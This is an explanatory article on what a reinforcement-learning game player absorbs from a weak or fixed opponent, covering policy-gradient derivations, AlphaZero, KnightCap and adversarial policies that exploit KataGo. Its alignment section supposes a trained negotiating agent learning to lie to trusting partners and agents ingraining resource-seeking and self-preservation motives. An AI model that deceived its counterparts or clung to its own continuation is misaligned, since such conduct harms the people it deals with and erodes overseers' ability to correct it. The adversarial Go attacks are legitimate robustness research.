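# Training a game-playing system against a weakened opponent: what passes into its own play and what does not

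## The claim, and the background needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what followed, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a board game, the score is usually the result of the game. The opponent can be a copy of the program, an older version of it, a different program or a person. Engineers sometimes choose a weak opponent because nothing better is available or because they want a system that is good at beating weak players.

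Suppose an engineer trains a chess system for a million games against a player who often blunders, or against one who attacks the enemy king in every game, whether or not the position justifies it. Will the system pick up its opponent's habits? A system that learns from results, rather than by imitation, has no obvious reason to copy a player it is beating, so one can argue that it won't acquire the opponent's faults. Most of this argument is sound, but judging the rest requires some vocabulary.

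### Policies, values and opponents

A player's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. In current systems, a neural network computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network. Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the central idea of the field as specifying the system's goal but not how it should behave. The designer of a chess system, for example, rewards wins and lets training find the moves.

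The *value* of a position is the average result a player can expect from it, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. (The learner's estimate of this number is also called "value".) For two-player games, Ding writes it as $V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$, the expected total reward from position $s$ when one side follows policy $\mu$ and the other follows policy $\nu$. The value depends on both policies, so a position with one extra pawn may be worth nearly 1 against a beginner and about 0 against a grandmaster. Both numbers are correct, since each is the true expectation against that opponent. When chess players evaluate a position, however, they usually mean the result if both sides played perfectly. An *objectively bad move* is one that worsens that result. A learner cannot look up the perfect-play result, and instead estimates value from its own games against the opponents it has played.

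In *fixed-opponent training*, the opponent does not learn. *TLeague* (2020), which presents a software framework for training game-playing systems, explains that the frozen opponent becomes part of the environment, so any ordinary reinforcement learning method can be used. If the opponent blunders, the learner is training in an environment where free pieces are common.

Such training aims at a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against one particular opponent. The best response to $\nu$ is the $\mu$ that maximizes $V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$. It may play badly against anyone else. A tutorial on the chess site Lichess, which explains how the Leela odds bots target human errors, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Always throwing paper is the best response to someone who always throws rock, but anyone who notices can beat it with scissors. A *Nash equilibrium*, by contrast, is a pair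 of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent, but it may miss easy points against a bad one.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines *self-play* as training in which the system models its opponent as using the system's own policy, so the opponent improves whenever the learner does. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the research group FAR AI credits the success of self-play to this built-in curriculum of gradually harder challenges. A fixed opponent provides no such curriculum. Once the learner beats it in nearly every game, the results carry little information about which moves were good.

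Engineers also combine these arrangements. The poker system in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against opponents from three pools: a league that it joins through self-play, a set of hand-written weak policies modelled on common human types, and frozen past versions of itself. Playing the weak policies is meant to teach the system to adapt to flawed play and exploit it. That design would make little sense if a system picked up flaws just by playing flawed opponents.

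### How an AlphaZero-type system learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that has become the standard model of learning by self-play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a policy $\mathbf{p}$, which is a list of move probabilities, and a single number $v$, which estimates the position's value. The system starts with random network parameters and only the rules of the game.

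It then plays against itself. Before each move it runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many continuations from the current position and favours moves that the network rates as probable and promising and that the search has not yet tried much. The moves that the search visits most often receive the highest search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the system chooses its move from those. It does this for both sides. When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$: 1, 0 or −1. The update then changes the network so as to reduce

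$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term shrinks as the value estimate approaches the actual result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. With the updated network the system plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

The *training target* for a move, which is the output the update pushes the network toward, comes from the learner's own search. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually somewhat better than the network's first guess. FAR AI describes the resulting loop, in which a better network improves the search and the improved search gives the network better targets. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. In chess, the system overtook Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess programs, after about four hours.

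According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, an account of the later and fuller evaluation, the trained system won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied its games, described how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power". AlphaZero had not trained against an outside attacker, so a system can acquire an attacking style without one. But it had trained against itself, so by the end of training its opponent was an attacker too. The case therefore doesn't show whether a system can acquire that style without facing any attacker.

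A match against an outside program counts as training only if the system learns from it. OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, the documentation of a small open-source version, describes actors that play the training games, a learner that updates the network, and evaluators that play a standard search program to measure progress. Only the actors' games reach the learner, so an opponent that appears only in test matches has no effect on what the system learns, however well or badly it plays.

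If a player who blunders replaces one of the two sides in self-play, the results depend partly on that player, and so do the *visited positions*, the distribution of positions that arise in training. The engineer must also decide what to do with the blundering player's moves. In self-play, the learner makes every move, so the network can train on both sides of the game. If the engineer still trained on both sides and used the blundering player's moves as targets, the network would be learning those moves by *imitation*.

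### The argument

The case for thinking that the blunders will not pass across has four steps.

1. Training updates the learner on its own moves and on the results of its games.
2. The opponent enters only through the positions it brings about and the results it allows.
3. So nothing in training pushes the learner towards the opponent's moves.
4. So the opponent's weakness need not appear in the learner's play.

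The opening premise is about how training is set up, so a designer can make it false, either deliberately or by handling the training data carelessly. When the premise holds, it is hard to dispute that the opponent influences the system only through positions and results, because a frozen opponent is part of the environment, which has no other way to influence the system. This claim can also be derived from the update rule.

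The claim that nothing pushes the learner towards the opponent's moves is true only in the sense that no update favours a move *because the opponent played it*. The rewards may still happen to favour the same mistake. Suppose the opponent never notices knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. It walks into forks, so the learner wins pieces, but it also fails to play them, so the learner isn't punished for leaving its own pieces open to a fork. The learner could end up with the opponent's defensive weakness without having copied anything. Whether it does depends on how far skill at giving forks carries over to avoiding them. There is some reason to expect this in an AlphaZero-type system, because the search uses the learner's own network to choose replies for both sides and may find the fork that the real opponent misses.

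The conclusion is modest. The premises support "need not appear", but not the stronger claim "will not appear". The conclusion also doesn't imply that the learner will play well, and the phrase "the results it allows" leaves room for a great deal to go wrong.

### What it would mean for the weakness to transfer

People who disagree about whether a weak opponent spoils a learner may be talking about different outcomes. One is that the learner makes the same errors as the opponent, such as leaving its queen undefended in the same kinds of position. The numbered argument bears most directly on this outcome. One could test for it by comparing the two players' mistakes position by position, to see whether they coincide more often than the opponent's mistakes coincide with those of a learner trained another way. Counting blunders is not enough, because two players can blunder equally often but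 in different positions.

The learner may also make different errors, ones the opponent does not make but fails to punish. In Go, researchers trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, a superhuman program that misjudges certain large circular groups of stones. An experienced Go player, commenting on the LessWrong forum under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, noticed that after reaching a theoretically winning position, the adversary would often blunder several times, fall back into a theoretically lost one, and only later win again. The commenter's explanation is that KataGo was unlikely to exploit these mistakes, so the adversary never learned that they were mistakes. Human players who use the same trick almost always shut off the counterplay once they are winning. This is one observer's reading, with no count of errors behind it, and KataGo is not a weak player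 in general. But the proposed mechanism is the one at issue here, and the adversary's carelessness in won positions clearly differs from KataGo's trouble with circular groups.

Finally, the learner might have no characteristic fault and be *merely weaker against strong players* than it would have been with better opposition. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, raised this possibility in a forum thread titled *I can't believe that so many people don't get it!*. Muller wrote that everybody agrees that learning Stockfish's weaknesses will improve a program's results against Stockfish. He wanted to know whether the program would then also do better against other engines, with no further training. In a test of this kind, the Go adversary seldom beat Go programs it had not trained against, even though, according to the same commenter, they misjudge the same positions; it had memorised sequences that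 worked on the specific program it trained against. "Weaker" also needs a baseline. A system that has played a million games against an opponent that blunders will be far stronger than when it started, but may still be far weaker than if it had played a million games against itself.

Human players show a related effect when they train against a strong opponent rather than a weakened one. Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, found that players with access to chess computers were less successful at exploiting a human opponent's blunder. The proposed explanation is that people lose concentration and blunder but computers do not, so someone who trains with a computer gets less practice at spotting the chance. The players' weakness matches a gap in their training rather than a weakness in the computer's play.

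The same distinctions apply to *style*, a stable preference among moves that is separate from strength. A learner that faces constant attacks might come to attack too, specialise in defence and counterattack, or play quiet positions badly because it rarely saw them.

### Why the question matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A designer who cannot specify a system's goals exactly may hope to influence them indirectly by choosing its training partners. The designer might choose naive partners to limit the system and keep it fairly harmless, or gentle partners to give it a gentle character. If the numbered argument is right, the designer can't rely on either approach. For example, a negotiating program might train only with trusting partners and be rewarded for the price it obtains. Nothing in that training pushes it to become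 trusting, and if lying to trusting people raises the price, the training pushes it to lie.

In *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo gives the agents that a system trains with a larger role than the chess puzzle suggests. He considers agents that train together in a rich simulated world, with a reward for something simple such as gathering food. He predicts that the reward function will not directly encourage their most interesting behaviour, because much of the selection pressure will come from the other agents. Agents competing for food might learn to form coalitions or invent ways of communicating. He worries that motives useful in almost every encounter, such as amassing resources, would become so ingrained that a little training on real tasks at the end would not remove them. The agents can influence one another in this way without copying, because each helps determine which behaviours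 succeed for the others.

Ngo's response is to do the shaping within the training environment. Agents would receive human instructions that often conflicted with what they already wanted, and would get large rewards for obeying. He presents this and related ideas in *Shaping safer goals*, a series of posts, and describes them as speculative brainstorming. One commenter on *Multi-agent safety* objected that the agents might learn to follow instructions only to serve motives they already had, such as staying alive. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that introducing instructions early, long before those motives became fixed, would prevent it.

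## How the opponent enters the learning update

An opponent affects the learner only through positions and results, as the formula for the training update implies. The derivation is shortest for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly to raise its average result. The derivation needs some changes for self-play and AlphaZero.

### The derivation

Write the learner's policy as $\mu_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters of its network, and the opponent's policy as $\nu$. In a game $\tau$, the learner plays move $a_t$ in position $s_t$. That produces a position $s'_t$ with the opponent to move, and the opponent replies with $b_t$. Chess has no dice, so the players' choices are the only source of chance, and the probability of the whole game is a product:

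$$P_\theta(\tau)=\prod_t \mu_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\nu(b_t\mid s'_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t \log\mu_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\sum_t\log\nu(b_t\mid s'_t)$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\theta$, which means asking how the sum would change if the learner's parameters changed slightly. The opponent's probabilities do not depend on the learner's parameters, so their derivative is zero and the second sum vanishes:

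$$\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\mu_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, goes through the same steps for a single agent, where the terms that vanish belong to the environment.

The quantity to be raised is the average result, $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,z(\tau)$, where $z(\tau)$ is 1, 0 or −1. Since the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, $\nabla_\theta P_\theta$ equals $P_\theta\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$, and so

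$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[z(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\mu_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ means the average over games. In practice, the program plays a batch of games, computes the bracketed expression for each one, averages the results and changes the parameters a little in that direction.

Suppose the network gives three legal moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the learner plays the third. Networks usually compute these probabilities from a raw score for each move. If the learner wins, the update raises the third move's score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3. If it loses, each score moves in the opposite direction, and after a draw the scores stay the same. The calculation uses the learner's move probabilities and the result of the game, but not the opponent's reply.

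The learner does not even need to know what the opponent's reply was. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which both players move at once and each observes the position, its own move and the reward, but never the other's move. Each player can still compute its whole update. A chess program can work out the opponent's move from the board, but its policy-gradient update does not train it to reproduce that move.

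### Where the opponent remains

The opponent's policy still appears in the formula twice. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) derives a version for two players that makes this easier to see. Adapted to a game with alternating moves, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_\theta,\nu}\Big[\sum_t Q^{\mu,\nu}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\mu_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $Q^{\mu,\nu}(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected result if the learner plays $a_t$ in $s_t$ and both players then follow their policies.

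The average is taken over games produced by both players' moves. If the opponent never answers the king's pawn with the Sicilian Defence, the average includes no Sicilian positions, and the learner gets no updates on them. The weight $Q^{\mu,\nu}$ also depends on the opponent. If the learner leaves its queen undefended, the weight on that move depends on how often the opponent takes the queen. An opponent's failure to take it can therefore make a bad move look good, even though the formula includes no reward for resembling the opponent.

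Most implementations subtract a *baseline*, such as the average result so far, from the raw result before using it as the weight. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the moves add up to one, but makes the updates less noisy. According to Stanford's course notes *2. Policy Gradients*, the update then makes any move less likely if its outcome was worse than expected. If a learner wins 95% of its games against a weak opponent and loses the rest, its average result is 0.9, so the moves of a won game get a weight of 0.1 and those of a lost game get −1.9. Each loss therefore counts nineteen times as much as a win, but wins are nineteen times as common, so wins and losses carry equal weight in total.

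According to the same notes, a single result is a noisy measure of every move that came before it. If the learner blunders on move 12 and wins on move 40, the update makes the blunder more likely, along with the learner's other moves. Over many games this should average out if the blunder worsens the learner's results on average, which it may not do against a weak enough opponent.

The derivation assumed that the opponent's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. Some methods deliberately drop that assumption. In *LOQA* (2024), the learner uses a model of an opponent that is also learning, and the modelled opponent's policy depends on what the learner does. The derivative of $\log\nu$ is then nonzero, so the update contains a term for the opponent's moves. This term changes the learner's behaviour so that the modelled opponent becomes more likely to choose moves that benefit the learner,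 but it does not make the learner copy the opponent's moves. If the opponent is frozen, the term is zero because the opponent's policy cannot respond to the learner.

### A fixed opponent as part of the environment

From the learner's side, a turn consists of making a move and then receiving a new position. Between the two, the opponent chose a reply, but a learner facing a frozen policy can treat that choice as chance. The probability of the next position is simply the probability of the reply that leads to it:

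$$T_\nu(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\nu(b_t\mid s'_t)$$

If the opponent takes an undefended queen 30% of the time, the learner trains in an environment where undefended queens survive 70% of the time. A machine that drew its replies at random with the same probabilities would provide the same training. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which trains programs to defeat a fixed victim, states the general result that freezing one player's policy turns the two-player game into a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a single agent acting in an uncertain world. The victim's policy becomes part of the transitions and rewards.

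The learner tends toward a best response to $\nu$ because single-agent methods look for the policy with the highest expected reward in their environment, which here includes $\nu$. In a game as small as noughts and crosses, a program can store a separate value for every position. If it keeps trying all the moves and takes suitably shrinking steps, its values converge to the true chances of winning against that opponent. A neural network playing chess has no such guarantee, but training still pushes it toward a best response. The resulting player may enter a position that is lost with perfect play because this opponent always makes a mistake there.

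The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *12.10 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describes how an opponent could play badly until the learner had settled on an unsound strategy, then switch to a different strategy that exploits it. The learner could then learn from the improved opponent. The opponent would have instilled a weakness of its own choosing, which need not be anything it ever did itself.

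*Value learning*, in which the program learns to evaluate positions and picks its moves from those evaluations, treats the opponent in the same way. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, describe a chess program that learned from games on internet servers. They define the next position $x_{t+1}$ as the board after the program's move *and* the opponent's response. In the simplest form of their method, the update is

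$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_t\big[v(x_{t+1})-v(x_t)\big]\nabla_\theta v(x_t)$$

where $v$ is the program's evaluation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Each evaluation moves towards the one that followed it. At the other extreme of the method, each moves towards the final result of the game, and a setting called $\lambda$ allows anything in between. Neither extreme contains a term that makes the opponent's move more likely. But the reply helps to determine $x_{t+1}$, so an unexpected blunder raises the evaluation of the position before it, a problem that Baxter and colleagues took steps to limit.

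### Self-play with one network

When a single network plays both sides, $\nu$ is the same function as $\mu_\theta$, and the opponent's terms no longer vanish. Simply differentiating White's average result would be a mistake, since it would also push Black towards moves that help White to win. Self-play methods instead hold the other side fixed while computing each side's update, and give each side its own result. If White's result is $z$, Black's is $-z$, and one game contributes

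$$z\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\mu_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;-\;z\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\mu_\theta(b_t\mid s'_t)$$

with White playing the moves $a_t$ and Black the moves $b_t$. The players that Daskalakis and colleagues analyse have separate parameters, but their updates have the same opposite signs.

The network trains on its opponent's moves here, and the sign of the update depends on the game's result. If the opponent, playing Black, leaves a rook undefended and loses, the update makes that move less likely the next time the network plays Black in that position. If the opponent finds a strong defence and wins, the update makes that defence more likely.

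This works only on average, because the update discourages the losing side's good moves along with its bad ones. It also requires the opposing copy to exploit the error at least some of the time. If the opponent never captures the undefended rook, leaving it undefended doesn't affect the result, so the update doesn't discourage it. Self-play can therefore preserve a blind spot that both sides share, even though neither imitates the other.

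Giving each side its own result also doesn't ensure that the players' policies converge. In simple games with simultaneous moves, two players who learn at the same rate can cycle, each adapting to a policy the other is already abandoning. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that this problem goes away if one player learns much more slowly than the other. The slow player's policies then come close, on average over training, to the best result it can guarantee against any opponent.

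### AlphaZero's two targets

AlphaZero's update has a different form. For each position in its training data, it reduces the loss

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

As before, $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ are the network's move probabilities and value estimate, $z$ is the result for the side to move, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search probabilities. The middle term is shorthand for $-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a$, which is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term penalizes large parameters, where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares and the constant $c$ sets the penalty's weight.

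The policy target $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ comes from counting. In training, Silver and colleagues ran 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation works its way down a tree of possible continuations, and at each position $s$ it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

Joshi (2025) sets out this rule in *Search-contempt*. AlphaZero inherited it from AlphaGo Zero. $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has already tried move $a$ in position $s$, and $n(s)$ is the total of these counts over all moves in $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the move led to, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gives the move. The constant $k$ controls how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less. After the simulations, dividing the counts at the top of the tree by their total gives $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

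If the 800 simulations split 600, 150 and 50 among three moves, the target is 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. During training the program draws its move at random from those probabilities, so it plays the third move about one time in sixteen, but the target is the same whichever move it plays. AlphaZero therefore trains on the distribution its search recommended, not on the moves that anyone played, including its own. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes the policy in AlphaGo Zero as a prediction of what the program will eventually decide to do.

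The value target $z$ comes from the game the players actually played, including any random choices and blunders. Christiano describes the value function $v$ as predicting who will win "if AlphaGo plays both sides". If a player who blunders takes one side, the same update trains $v$ to predict the result of AlphaGo against that player.

The policy term does not contain $z$, so winning a game does not directly reinforce the moves that the learner made in it. This gives AlphaZero some protection that a policy gradient lacks. If the learner blundered and still won, but the search gave most of its simulations to a better move, the update favours the better move. The opponent influences the policy only indirectly, because results change $v$, $v$ changes later searches, and those searches produce new policy targets.

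An engineer who adds an outside opponent to this system can keep the network from imitating that opponent in two ways. One is to exclude the positions where the opponent is to move from the training data. The other is to run the learner's own search on those positions and use the output as the training target, so that the network learns what it should have played in the opponent's place.

### The opponent inside the search

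AlphaZero's search uses the learner's own network for both sides, so the simulated opponent is roughly as good as the learner and gets better as the search proceeds. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) contrasts this kind of search, which averages evaluations, with the *minimax* rule of older chess programs, in which the opponent is always assumed to choose the reply that is worst for the program. The average gives weight to weak replies at first, but it approaches the minimax value as the simulations concentrate on the opponent's best moves.

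With an outside training opponent, the two targets can refer to different opponents. The result $z$ depends on the actual opponent, while $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ gives the search's move preferences against a player like the learner. The search may therefore find a knight fork that the actual opponent would miss. This is only a limited safeguard against learning to ignore forks, because the search evaluates the positions at the ends of its lines with $v$, which has learned from games in which the opponent never played one. The resulting distortion affects slower positional dangers more than dangers the search can reach within its simulations.

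Assuming a strong opponent can also lead to worse results. In queen odds chess, where one side starts without its queen, Joshi tested ordinary search against a fixed opponent. The side without the queen won 23% of games when it searched 100 positions per move and 35% with 800, but only 25% with 20,000. More search made its play resemble the best play in normal chess, which doesn't suit a player who needs the opponent to make mistakes. Joshi's remedy is to keep the imagined opponent weak during the search.

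Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022), in *BRExIt*, measured how training suffers when the search models the opponent with the learner's own policy. They trained Connect4 learners for 48 hours against frozen opponents, using methods from the same family as AlphaZero. The standard version guided the search with the learner's own policy at every turn. A modified version used the opponent's real policy at the opponent's turns, though the search could still override it. They estimated a probability of more than 97% that a modified run would end with a higher win rate than a standard one. These win rates are against the training opponent, so they show that the modified version came closer to the best response to that opponent, but they are weak evidence of how either learner would do against others.

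Hernandez and colleagues also gave some networks an additional output, trained to predict the opponent's moves. Here the opponent's moves are training targets, but only for an output that does not choose the learner's moves. This training can still affect the policy indirectly because the outputs share most of the network. The learner did better than the standard version when the search used the predictions and worse when the search ignored them. In the latter case, a standard run had an estimated 80% probability of finishing ahead. The lower win rate shows that training one output on the opponent can disturb the others, but it is not evidence that the policy had begun to resemble the opponent's.

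### Imitation, and the methods compared

Imitation reduces a much simpler loss, which Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\mu_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of positions and the moves that someone played in them. Reducing this loss pushes the network along $\nabla_\theta\log\mu_\theta(a\mid s)$, the same quantity as in the policy gradient. But every move now has a weight of +1, whoever played it and however the game ended. If $\mathcal{D}$ includes the opponent's moves, the update makes the opponent's blunders more likely in exactly the positions where they occurred.

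| Method | What the update pushes the network towards | Are the opponent's moves training targets? | How the opponent affects learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, fixed opponent | The learner's own moves, weighted by the result | No | Through the positions that arise and the results |
| Policy gradient, self-play with one network | Both sides' moves, each weighted by that side's result | Yes, but a loss discourages them | Through positions, results and the signed updates |
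| Value learning | A later evaluation or the final result | No | Through the next position, which includes the reply, and the results |
| AlphaZero | The search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result $z$ | No | Through positions and $z$, and through later searches that use $v$ |
| Imitation | Every move in the data | Yes, if the data include them | Directly, blunders included |

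## How an opponent's errors distort what the learner values

A learner can get worse at a game without copying any of its opponent's moves, because it learns from results against that one opponent. Two small calculations show how this happens. Both count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, which ranks moves in the same order as the earlier scale of 1, 0 and −1.

### A trap and a careless move

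Suppose the learner must choose between two moves in a level position. The sound move leads to a draw. The other sets a trap: an opponent who falls into it loses, and an opponent who sees it wins. The training opponent falls into the trap 70% of the time, so the trap scores

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0=0.7$$

against 0.5 for the sound move. A learner that maximizes its results will set the trap. Against perfect play the trap scores 0, so the learner now prefers an objectively bad move. It didn't get this habit from the opponent, whose fault is falling into traps and who may never have set one.

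The estimate of 0.7 is correct for this opponent and causes problems only when the learner plays someone else. If the opponent errs with probability $q$, the trap scores $q$, so the learner comes to prefer it to the sound move only when $q$ is above 0.5. Against an opponent who falls for the trap one time in five, the learner would still play the sound move.

In the other calculation, the learner has a won position. A careful move always wins, and a careless one wins unless the opponent finds the refutation, the reply that exposes the mistake. A perfect opponent would find it the first time, but this one finds it only 2% of the time, so the careless move scores 0.98 on average and the careful one scores 1. The careful move still ranks higher, but only by 0.02. A single result of the careless move has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.98\times0.02}=0.14$, so the average of $n$ tries has a standard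 error of about $0.14/\sqrt n$. The gap equals two standard errors when $n$ is 196, so the learner has to reach the position and play the careless move about 200 times before the results clearly show that it is worse. After 34 tries, there is still an even chance that the learner has never seen the refutation.

For a refutation rate $r$, the same calculation gives $4(1-r)/r$ visits, or roughly $4/r$ when $r$ is small. If the opponent never finds the refutation, the two moves score the same, and more play won't show which is better.

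After the opening, chess positions seldom recur exactly, so a learner collects its 200 visits across positions that its network treats as similar. This works if the careless moves share a feature that the network can learn. A search can also find refutations that the opponent misses, as with the knight forks.

### KnightCap and the blunders it tried to ignore

The designers of KnightCap, a 1998 chess program that learned by playing on internet servers, foresaw the problem with the trap. They did not want the program to rate a position higher just because an opponent had blundered there.

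KnightCap chose its moves by minimax search, scoring the positions at the ends of the lines it examined. The score was a weighted sum of features such as material, castling and doubled pawns, and learning meant adjusting the weights. The learning method, TDLeaf(λ), starts from the observation that the search acts on the score of a position several moves ahead, and not on the score of the position on the board. After each game, the program therefore took every position $x_t$ in which it had been about to move, followed the line of best play that its search had found, and recorded the position $x^l_t$ at the end of that line, called the *leaf*. It then computed the change in evaluation from one leaf to the next,

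$$d_t=v(x^l_{t+1})-v(x^l_t),$$

with the result of the game standing in for the last evaluation, and changed the weights by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_t\nabla_\theta v(x^l_t)\sum_{j\ge t}\lambda^{\,j-t}d_j .$$

A rise in the evaluation at move 20 thus raises the evaluations of earlier positions, but less so the further back they are. Baxter and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.7, based on how long a mistake in chess usually takes to have an effect. They also squeezed the evaluations into a range from −1 to 1, with an extra pawn initially worth 0.25.

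At the start, every weight except those for material was zero. The program played 25 games on the Free Internet Chess Server without learning, which gave it a rating of 1650, about the level of a decent club player. With learning switched on, it reached 2150, the level of a human master, after 308 games in three days. Two repeat runs ended at a similar level, though one took nearly twice as many games, partly because the program was short of memory. In *TDLeaf(λ)*, a companion paper, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver put the final rating at 2110, which is within the margin of error. They also tried learning from the positions on the board instead of the leaves, but the rating rose by only about 200 points in 300 games.

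To guard against learning from blunders, KnightCap set every positive $d_t$ to zero unless it had predicted the opponent's move. Suppose it evaluates its position at −0.2, and the opponent then leaves a rook where KnightCap can take it, raising the evaluation to 0.7. The unmodified update would treat the rise of 0.9 as evidence that the earlier positions were better than they had looked. If the opponent plays the predicted move and the evaluation still rises, an unexpected blunder can't be the explanation, so KnightCap probably did undervalue the position. Negative changes always counted, because Baxter and colleagues regarded any fall in the evaluation as a sign of a mistake.

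This rule makes the learner's estimate of the trap pessimistic. In the 70% of games where the opponent falls into the trap, the program discards the rise in its evaluation if it had predicted a better reply. In the other 30%, it keeps the drop in its evaluation. The estimated value of setting the trap therefore decreases towards its value against good play, as intended.

The rule does less about KnightCap's own careless moves, because it works only for errors that the program can already recognize. If the search finds the refutation just after the careless move, the evaluation falls and the program learns from the drop, even if the opponent then fails to play the refutation. But if neither the search nor the opponent finds it, the evaluation doesn't change and the rule has nothing to correct.

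It is unknown whether the rule helped in practice. Baxter and colleagues later relaxed it so that it applied only against lower-rated opponents, reasoning that predicting a stronger player's blunders is a useful skill. They could not tell whether the change made any difference. The 500-point rise shows that a program can learn quickly with the rule in place, but it gives little indication of what would have happened without it.

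Baxter and colleagues gave more weight to the choice of opponents, and argued against self-play. Self-play had worked very well in backgammon, but the dice make every backgammon game different, and the program had played several hundred thousand games. Chess has no dice, so a program that always picks its top move will play much the same game against itself again and again. KnightCap's early games against itself, when its evaluation counted only material, also looked nothing like the games of human players at its level. A stronger human opponent could force it into positions that it evaluated wrongly. To test their argument, they trained a version by self-play for 600 games, twice as many as in the original run. This version scored 11 points out of 100 in a match against the version trained on the server.

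This is good evidence against self-play with few games and no randomness, but not against AlphaZero's self-play, which samples its training moves at random and runs for millions of games. It also doesn't support training against weak opponents. Most players on the server preferred opponents of about their own strength, so KnightCap faced stronger players as it improved. A fixed opponent that blunders would provide neither the variety of those players nor their increasing strength.

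### Adversaries trained against a frozen KataGo

A much larger experiment shows how far a learner's preferences can drift from good play when it has only one opponent to beat. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the Go adversaries mentioned earlier against a frozen copy of KataGo, which they call the victim.

The adversary started with a random network and learned by a version of AlphaZero's method with two changes. It trained only on positions where it was its own turn to move, because the aim was to exploit the victim, KataGo, and not to mimic it. Its search also took the victim's moves from KataGo's own network, so it planned against KataGo and not a copy of itself. Since a random network would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo, Wang and colleagues began with early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time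 the adversary was winning often enough. Later they also let the victim search more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large circular group of stones, then surrounds the group and captures it. This adversary won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo did not search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough search to make it superhuman. The unrepaired KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games to this adversary when it examined ten million positions per move.

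Both adversaries lose to amateurs. One member of the team, a novice at Go, played two games against each and won all four. Wang and colleagues also put the stronger adversary on a public Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversaries often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

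The trap calculation describes these games well. In one closely analysed game, the adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. Those moves barely reduced the adversary's chance of winning, because KataGo was going to lose the circular group later. The adversary acquired neither KataGo's blind spot nor its strengths, though it had played a superhuman opponent throughout the later stages of training.

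Its play also contains careless errors, the unpunished blunders in won positions described earlier. David Wu, who created KataGo and so knows the victim well, reported them in a comment under the name polytope. In other comments on the page *All of polytope's Comments + Replies*, he describes himself as KataGo's main developer, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary project's website, gives the developer's name as Wu.

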